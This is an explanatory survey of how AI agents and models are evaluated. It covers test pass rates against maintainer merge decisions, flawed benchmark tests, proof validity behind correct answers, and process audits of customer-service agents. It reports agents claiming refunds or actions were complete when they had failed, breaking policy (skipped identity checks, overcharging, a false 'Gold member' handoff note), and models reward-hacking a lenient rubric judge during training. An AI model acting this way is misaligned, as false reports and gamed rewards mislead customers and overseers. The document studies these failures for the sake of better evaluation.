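Maintainers can also turn down good work. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 percent of problems and maintainers would merge its changes on 25 percent. Its corrected merge rate is 25/0.68, or about 37 percent, and the gap between its test pass rate and its merge rate shrinks from 35 percentage points to 23.

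The real averages were close to this example. The gap between the test score and the merge rate was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. Those figures imply an average test score of about 58 percent and a merge rate of about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

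Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject 32 percent of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Under that assumption, about 58 percent of the changes that passed the tests were good. If maintainers also accept one bad change in ten, the figure falls to about 50 percent. The gap is well established, but its size is uncertain, partly because the 68 percent comes from only 47 reviews. The 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the average gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points.

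The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- the change did not properly solve the problem;
- it broke other code;
- its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

In the first two cases, the software didn't work and the tests didn't detect it, so the outcome check measured too little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code didn't do its main job. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly in that many changes that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

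Poor code quality looks more like a fault in the agent's process, but the maintainers saw only the finished change. An agent that breaks a convention may never have opened the files that follow it, or may have read them and misjudged what mattered. The maintainers also could not have noticed a breach of procedure, such as a customer-service agent failing to verify an identity. Their verdicts measure the result more fully than the tests do, but are only indirect evidence about the reasoning.

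METR also warns that each agent submitted only once, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

Estimates of ability still depend heavily on the choice of check. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when maintainers judge the code. These estimates are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length. Across the five models, test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the gap was widening.

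### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

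The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

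The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to review, which were ones that models often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent.

METR found far fewer mistakes of this kind. When its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 problems. METR's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because a test that is too strict can still reject a change that is bad. Also, METR's 27 problems were not a random sample, and OpenAI looked where flawed tests were most likely.

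GPT-5.2 passed the flawed tests for 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and inferred that hidden tests would check the new behavior. A developer who knew Django's history might do the same, so the reasoning wasn't necessarily bad. But only the written reasoning showed that the model had relied on its memory of Django, which makes the pass weak evidence of how it would handle a problem whose solution it had never seen.

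OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that they let incomplete solutions pass. In 9.4 percent of all the tasks, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main problem.

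The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to that score, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes could come from incomplete solutions, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memorized solutions.

### Benchmarks written by maintainers

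Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainer's decision on whether to merge code into its benchmark, FrontierCode. For the first version, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them. The work took more than 40 hours per task. Lu and colleagues explain that some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

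A language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the names and structure that the agent chose, so that the tests don't reject valid code. To keep the grading from accepting bad code, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution, and then tightens the criteria. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the problem.

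In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. The maintainer therefore made printing the whole warning through the function a blocking requirement.

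No test of the program's current output could catch this fault, because it causes problems only when someone changes the code. The maintainer's criterion is a proxy for an outcome that comes too late to measure, much as a medical rubric is a proxy for what eventually happens to the patient. It also depends on the maintainer's forecast, which could be wrong if nobody ever changes the function.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough agent fixes both.

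| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. SWE-2 was close behind the leaders on the old version but scores about half as high as they do on the new one. Scores fell overall partly because the gate is harder to pass with more blockers, so a score of 45.5 percent doesn't mean that the agent's typical solution is less than half right.

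FrontierCode's scores also depend on whose standards define the blockers. METR's maintainers declined about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's blocker may be a minor comment to another. Careful review can make a criterion clear and consistent, but other maintainers may still disagree that it should block a merge.

### Right answers with invalid solutions

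Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, but two 2025 studies found that the solutions behind it were usually invalid. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven evaluators, who were former national-level Olympiad medalists or had doctoral-level training, marked the models' solutions as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

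One of their illustrations asks for all functions f such that

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y).

The model tries f(x) = kx, confirms that it works, and gives it as the answer. The answer is correct, but a solution also has to prove that no other function works. That proof is the harder part, and the model doesn't attempt it.

On problems with a definite final answer, the five models answered between 31 and 63 percent correctly. None of the right answers from DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini came with a fully correct solution, compared with 12.5 percent of those from o1 and 14.3 percent of those from o3-mini. These percentages could come from very small counts, such as one valid solution among eight right answers for o1 and two among fourteen for o3-mini, so the exact rates are uncertain. The general finding doesn't depend on them, since no model produced correct solutions to more than 3.8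 percent of all the problems.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the same gap on a larger scale with IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new problems by Olympiad medalists. An ordinary inequality problem requires a proof and has no final answer that a program can check. Sheng and colleagues instead asked models for the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true, or for the correct sign between two expressions. They still told the models to solve each problem in rigorous steps.

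Earlier work such as *Proof or Bluff* used human graders. IneqMath uses five model judges, one for the final answer and four for common faults in the steps: generalizing from a few examples, skipping part of the argument, rounding where exact values are needed, and miscalculating. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges. The last column below shows the share of right answers with acceptable steps, calculated as overall accuracy divided by answer accuracy.

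| Model | Right answer | Right answer and acceptable steps | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Average of all models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

The two measures produced very different rankings. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, while o3 had fewer right answers than average but the most complete solutions. The ranking also depended on how much text the models were allowed to write. With a higher limit, o3's overall accuracy rose to about 31 percent, while o1's stayed at 8 percent.

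Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain the gap. The judge for skipped steps was right on 96 percent of the solutions that people had labeled, and it found skipped steps in 85 percent of the models' solutions. Even if all of its errors were false alarms, about four fifths of the models' solutions would still skip steps. The judge for miscalculations was right only 71 percent of the time, but it rejected 7 percent of solutions, so it has little effect on the total.

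Some of these failures were plainly bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the most common fault in four of the five models was inventing facts, such as theorems that don't exist. A skipped step is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no argument for it or may have worked one out but omitted it from the written solution.

In both studies, however, the answer check also measured too little. The task in an Olympiad problem is to prove something, so the final number is only a small part of the result. Someone who needs that number for an engineering calculation could be satisfied with it alone, and would see an invalid derivation mainly as a warning that the next answer may be wrong.

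### A smaller gap in the best models

The models in those two studies are now far behind the leading ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) reported that the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas earlier research had found that it grew with model size.

As part of their evidence, Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models on 300 short logical proofs, half of them correct. The models had to decide whether each proof was valid and, if it wasn't, identify the first error. They scored the models once on the yes-or-no verdict alone and once on the full task.

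| Model | Right verdict | Full task | Full task as share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than guesses, and it lost more than half of its score when it had to explain them. The best models lost only 3 points. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that these models were already near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap. But a high verdict score doesn't guarantee a high full score. A model that got 97 percent of verdicts right but never identified the error in a flawed proof would score at most 50 percent on the full task, because half of the proofs are flawed.

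The comparison is only indirect evidence about the gap in the 2025 studies, because it concerns how well models check other proofs, not whether their own right answers come with valid solutions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that even top models often write an invalid step that they would reject when shown it alone, so a model that can recognize valid reasoning doesn't always produce it.

Contests that require full proofs provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on two contests that check only final answers, and that models also did well on difficult proof contests. Human reviewers checked the automatic grading of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found it accurate. A year earlier, Mahdavi and colleagues had found that models almost always failed to tell valid solutions from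 invalid ones. Proof-writing and proof-grading have therefore both improved a great deal, although no one has repeated the 2025 comparisons on the same problems with the newest models.

### Proofs that a computer checks

If a computer can check the proof itself, a correct result can't rest on an invalid argument. The writer has to state the proof in a formal language, giving a rule for each step and the statements the rule applies to. The checker confirms that those statements are already established and that the rule gives the stated conclusion. It accepts the proof only if every step passes and the last one is the statement to be proved.

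One of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's problems gives two premises, "B if and only if A" and "B", and asks for a proof of "A and B". A valid proof has three steps:

1. From the first premise, conclude "if B then A".
2. From that and the second premise, conclude "A".
3. Combine "A" with the second premise to get "A and B".

In the first step, GPT-5.2 mistakenly used the rule that gives "if A then B" when it needed the opposite direction. Its intended conclusion and the statement it had to prove were both true, so a check of the last line alone would have accepted the proof. But the checker examines each step and can detect the error.

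An agent can pass an ordinary answer check through unsound reasoning, but it cannot pass a proof check with an unsound written argument, because the check tests whether that argument is sound. A separate rubric score for the argument's logical validity would therefore add no information.

A checker can also reject a proof whose main idea is sound. On a longer problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English but misread how the formal language groups three statements joined by "and", so the proof failed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a more tolerant checker that repairs small slips like this and looks for the first serious error. On their basic proof-writing task, the best models scored close to the maximum with the tolerant checker. With the strict one, all but the top three fell below 80 percent. The strict score therefore measures mastery of the notation as well as reasoning,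 so it suits only evaluators who want to measure both.

A checked proof doesn't show how the agent found it. The agent may have understood the problem at once or tried thousands of arguments until one passed. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but an evaluator who wants to know how much work the next proof will take needs the record of attempts.

The checker verifies a proof of the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Someone could translate the Olympiad question about functions as the statement that f(x) = kx satisfies the equation. The checker would accept a one-line proof, even though the statement omits the hard part of the problem. A person who understands the question still has to compare it with the formal version, but that usually takes far less reading than checking the proof.

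## Audits of how agents reached, or only claimed, success

In customer service tasks, a program can compare the final database with the correct one, but it can't check whether the agent gave the customer true information or asked permission before changing a booking. Several teams have therefore reread the records of finished runs, already knowing the outcomes, to see how the agents reached them.

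Much of this work uses τ-bench and its successors, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy on matters such as refunds. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

### Tasks completed by breaking the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited τ-bench runs by three models with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It has four axes:

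- utility, or whether the agent completed the task by the benchmark's own test;
- efficiency, which covers time, turns, tokens and unnecessary tool calls;
- interaction quality, such as whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions;
- procedural integrity, or whether the agent's actions followed the policy, and whether its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were true.

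A completed task must then pass six checks, four on integrity and two on interaction (respecting the customer's wishes and answering their questions). Efficiency doesn't affect whether it passes. GPT-5 judged each conversation using the policy and the correct solution.

| Domain and model | Tasks completed | Completed and passed the gate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
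| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, the gate puts Kimi ahead of Mistral. It also lowers repeated success rates. GPT-5 completed 58 percent of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but it passed the gate in all four attempts on only 24 percent of them. GPT-5 passed each check in at least 83 percent of its retail runs, but a successful run must pass all six to pass the gate.

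Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of the flags. Counting the other seven as successes would raise each model's gated success rate by only one or two points. Because they read only flagged runs, this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make.

The confirmed cases vary widely in seriousness. In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member." The run earned full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well have trusted the note and granted compensation that the customer wasn't entitled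 to. In a milder case, Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, without mentioning that the policy allows a cabin upgrade. The gate scores both runs zero, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores severity.

Cao and colleagues note that the audit can't detect an agent that does and says the right things for bad reasons, because it measures conduct, not reasoning. An agent can also reason correctly and then say something false. Kimi booked the right flights for one customer but told the customer that a connection left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. According to Cao and colleagues, the agent had converted the time correctly in its written reasoning. A judge who scored only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong with the conversion.

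Some flagged runs revealed faults in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and eventually offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. The judge marked this as a broken promise. The benchmark marked the run as a success because the database hadn't changed, and would have marked it as a failure if GPT-5 had made the booking. GPT-5 had made a real mistake earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer after they had refused a transfer.

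### Which breaches matter to a customer

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and then checks the record of the agent's run against them. The researchers applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench, which adds telecom support to the airline and retail tasks. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one rule.

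In one of these runs, a customer suspected that she had booked several flights by mistake. The agent found the conflicts and canceled the two reservations she chose. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100. It flagged the agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, commenting that her itinerary now made more sense, and not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Skipping that lookup may not have broken a company rule, because the step came from a plan that a language model had written for the task.

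The table lists some of the breaches that AgentPex found. The counts cover all of a model's runs, including failed ones.

| Breach | Model | Count | Possible harm to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent text together with a tool call | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | None by itself |
| Did not check a change afterward | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | A failed change goes unnoticed |
| Added amounts without the calculator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | A wrong amount, if the sum is wrong |
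| Made a subjective comment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | Little or none |
| Skipped a required identity check | o4-mini | 7 | A stranger could change the account |

Sending text with a tool call accounts for 449 of 723 recorded breaches, or 62 percent. The rule against it may matter to a developer whose software expects either text or a tool call, but a customer would hardly notice the breach. Sharma, Barke and Zorn don't report how many of the 48 runs contained only this breach, so we can't treat the 83 percent as the share of successes with a serious problem.

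Common but trivial breaches can also distort a comparison between models. The model that skipped identity checks, o4-mini, had the highest overall compliance score, at 62.9, compared with 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 57.6 for Claude. Its lead was larger on rules about the order and combination of steps, where it scored 80.6, GPT-4.1 63.7 and Claude 59.2. GPT-4.1 sent text with a tool call 29 times, while o4-mini never did. A company choosing a support agent would probably prefer one that sends unnecessary text to one that sometimes skips identity checks. AgentPex has severity levels and limits how far good scores can offset a critical one, but o4-mini still ranked first.

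The violation rate an audit finds also depends on which rules it checks. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabeled runs from τ³-bench for policy violations and found them in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents broke none of the applicable rules in 91.2 percent of 2,640 trials, but that benchmark checks for specific forbidden actions and changes, not for every breach of a long policy. Its agents completed the whole task without a violation in only 66.8 percent of the trials, so most failures came from agents that obeyed the rules but did the work incorrectly or didn't finish it.

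Audits can themselves contain errors. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) had to correct its labels after a second implementation of the rules showed that the original labeling program had paired some completed τ-bench actions with the results of unrelated actions.

### Right answers below a reasoning threshold

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), a similar audit of question answering, reported flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. Advani collected 10,734 written solutions from three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions covered school mathematics, science, and facts that a model has to combine from several sources.

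To illustrate the problem, Advani describes a model asked to find 15 percent of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates the product as 12 instead of 16. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right.

Language-model judges gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani classified a solution as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. One bad step lowers the average less in a longer solution.

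| Solution | Average | Flawed at 0.7 | Flawed at 0.8 | Flawed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, one wrong | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 steps, one partly flawed | 0.83 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 steps, one wrong | 0.90 | No | No | No |

One wrong step therefore makes a four-step solution flawed but not a five-step one, even if the answer depends on that step. The effect of judges' mistakes also varies with the number of steps. If judges wrongly gave 0 to one sound step in ten, 34 percent of flawless four-step solutions would fall below 0.8, compared with 8 percent of flawless five-step solutions. Some of the difference between models could come from how they divide their work into steps.

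Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but reports the share of flawed solutions only at 0.8, where it is 50 to 69 percent. That share can only rise or stay the same as the threshold rises. How much it would change depends on how many solutions have averages close to 0.8, and short solutions can have only a few possible averages. A four-step solution scored without partial credit, for example, can't have an average between 0.75 and 1.

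The paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges on the three-level scale. The supplement lists DeepSeek and Gemini models and gives a yes-or-no question about whether the supplied context fully supports a step. Under that question, a judge could mark a true statement as a flaw because the model drew it from its own knowledge. The study is reasonable evidence that small models often reach right answers through solutions that contain errors, which other studies also found. The figure of 50 to 69 percent is much less certain and is weak evidence about current leading models.

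### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

Agents also fail while reporting success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, and 1,730 of the runs failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36 percent, the agent reported in its last message that an action, such as a refund, was complete. Advani calls this false success. In another 44 percent, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The remaining messages were ambiguous.

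The share of failed runs in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. These shares don't by themselves show which agent misleads more customers, because that also depends on how often each agent fails. For example, an agent that fails in 10 percent of runs and claims success in half of those failures misleads 5 percent of its customers, while one that fails in 40 percent of runs and claims success in a fifth of those failures misleads 8 percent.

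Advani identified these claims by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been," and for signs of an admission such as "I cannot." In a check of 200 runs, a person agreed with the labels 91.5 percent of the time. But this search can't distinguish a false statement from a true one about the wrong action. For example, an agent that cancels a booking it should have left alone and reports the cancellation has failed the task without lying.

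A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this dependence on wording because agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 76 percent of the failed runs that had such a record. They used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes runs that stopped without recording anything.

Advani reports that Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. When Qwen falsely claimed success, its reasoning averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. But GPT-5.2, which had the lowest rate of false success, can also reason before answering. The comparison therefore shows only that training a model to reason doesn't reliably prevent false claims of success, not that it causes them.

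A record like Qwen's could easily earn a high reasoning score. It can contain a plan, references to the policy, a calculation and a clear conclusion, all of which many rubrics reward. A judge who sees only the conversation may not notice that the database entry is missing. If a rubric gives equal credit for understanding the request, citing the policy, explaining the steps and confirming a resolution, an agent that falsely confirms a refund could get all four points, while one that admits it couldn't issue the refund might get three. Neither gets credit for the outcome, so with weights of 0.6 for outcome and 0.4 for reasoning, the agent that made the false claim scores 0.40 overall and the honest one scores 0.30.

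Advani tested whether judges could recognize the failures, but didn't collect reasoning scores. With the agent's last message removed, the best of five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told a false success from a real one in about 64 percent of pairs, where guessing would get 50. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the best result. When the judges compared a false success with an honest failure, they considered the honest agent more likely to have failed in about 70 to 82 percent of pairs, although both had failed.

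Rewriting the closing messages provided more direct evidence that wording affects judges. GPT-4o turned honest admissions of failure into confident reports of success, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. The rewrites changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 11 of 45 cases each. Newer judges may be harder to mislead.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation checks whether an agent's claims match its actions, but its gate applies that check only to successful runs. An evaluator who wants to catch false success has to apply it to failed runs as well, and preferably compare the claims with the database instead of asking a judge whether they sound right.

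False success accounted for only 3 percent of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The simulated customer in those tasks can also take actions and see whether the problem is fixed, which may discourage false claims. But telecom differs from the other domains in other ways, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

### When a shortcut is harmless

One objection to process scoring is that procedures exist to produce good results, so an agent that gets the result another way deserves full credit. The most common breach in AgentPex supports this objection, as do cases where an agent notices and fixes its own mistake before anyone is affected.

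In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of recovery happens. Their method replays an agent's tool calls in order and records the first one that the system can't execute, for instance because the call refers to a record that doesn't exist. A program decides this without a judge, and it accepts any valid sequence of calls, not just a reference solution. In one setup, Llama-4 Maverick wrote a plan and then followed it without having it checked. It succeeded in 148 of 200 tasks, but it made at least one invalid call in 138 of those successes. Requiring every call to be valid would have cut its success rate from 74 to 5 percent.

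Many such errors do no damage. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact by entering a phone number where the system requires an internal identifier. The system rejects the request and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the number, finds the identifier and deletes the right contact. The user gets the same result as in a run without the error, but later.

But that error was harmless because the system blocked it. If the agent had entered another contact's identifier, the call would have been valid and would have removed the wrong person from the list. Counting invalid calls is therefore more useful for finding waste and unreliable planning, and doesn't measure harm. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94 percent of tasks whether or not a second model call checked its plan first, but the share of runs with only valid calls rose from 47 to 94 percent with the check.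 In τ³-bench's airline and retail tasks, checking the plan brought no consistent benefit.

A shortcut that does no harm in one run can still cause errors over many runs. In a run that AgentPex flagged, Claude added $248 and $259 without the calculator and correctly got $507. If an agent gets such sums wrong 1 percent of the time, 10,000 refunds will include about 100 wrong amounts. The outcome check can measure this risk if it verifies the amounts over enough runs. Also deducting points each time the agent skips the calculator would count the same risk twice.

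The outcome check can't measure the risk of skipping an identity check if every simulated customer is who they claim to be. Even if one caller in 1,000 were an impostor, a benchmark with 164 tasks would have only a 15 percent chance of including one, so an agent that never verified anyone would probably get a perfect score. An evaluator therefore has to score the identity check directly.

Procedure is also part of the task when it changes what the customer receives. A cancellation leaves the database in the same state whether the customer approved it or the agent made it without asking, but only the approved one respects the customer's decision. A customer who is told the wrong departure time also gets worse service than one who is told the right time. In one of Mistral's successful runs, the agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. That is a bad result rather than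 a shortcut, because the customer would object to the charge itself.

An operator can also make a step mandatory for reasons that aren't visible in a single run, such as a legal duty to keep records. Skipping that step is a failure to follow instructions even if it causes no harm, but the penalty should still reflect the risk. Gritta and colleagues suggest that a protocol might waive the penalty when an agent recalls a web address from memory instead of searching for it, but not when it recalls a critical fact that it should have looked up.

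Holding an agent to a procedure is fair only if the agent could have followed it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, first checks that a solution exists within the strictest policy, because a policy can forbid a step that the task requires. Agents also need access to the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) hid those facts from the models, and each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Operators have good reason to prevent such violations, but the violations are poor evidence of bad reasoning, because careful thought would not have revealed the missing facts.

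## Training experiments in which the rubric score is the target

Developers also train models using the rubric score as a reward, so the model learns to write whatever scores higher. If a weakness in the rubric or its judge gives a high score to a mistake the model makes occasionally, training can make that mistake common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

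### From rubric to reward

In each training step, the model writes several responses to the same question, a judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0), and a program combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = (sum of w × g over desired features + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over faults) / (sum of |w| over all criteria),

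where w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. The result always lies between 0 and 1, because avoiding a fault earns points instead of merely preventing a deduction. The reply about the bleeding hemophilia patient, which scored 0 under HealthBench's formula, would earn 7/35, or 0.20, under this one.

A widely used training method called GRPO then compares the responses to each question with one another:

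advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, which can magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose four responses all deserve 0.60, but the judge wrongly gives one of them 0.70. The group average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so that response has an advantage of 1.73. The advantage would be the same if the judge's error were only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the error.

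### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions in medicine and science. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used the same rubrics to regrade responses from different stages of training. The panel's grades were not used in the training.

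Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
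| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise from 39 to 65 percent doesn't necessarily mean that false credits became more frequent. If the model earns 39 false and 61 genuine new credits in one period, then 39 false and 21 genuine in a later one, the false share rises to 65 percent only because genuine credits fell. But other measurements confirm that the model trained with the weak judge stopped improving. Its reward from that judge kept rising, while its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Its score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

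The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They counted a requirement as met when the response met only part of it, treated something the response only implied as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Peng and colleagues found the first mistake in judges of agents' work, too. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did. The rejected share again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

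The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, its members scored 79 to 81 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The unanimity rule makes the panel less likely to reject credit wrongly, but a human expert might still have given some of the credit in the 15 to 21 percent.

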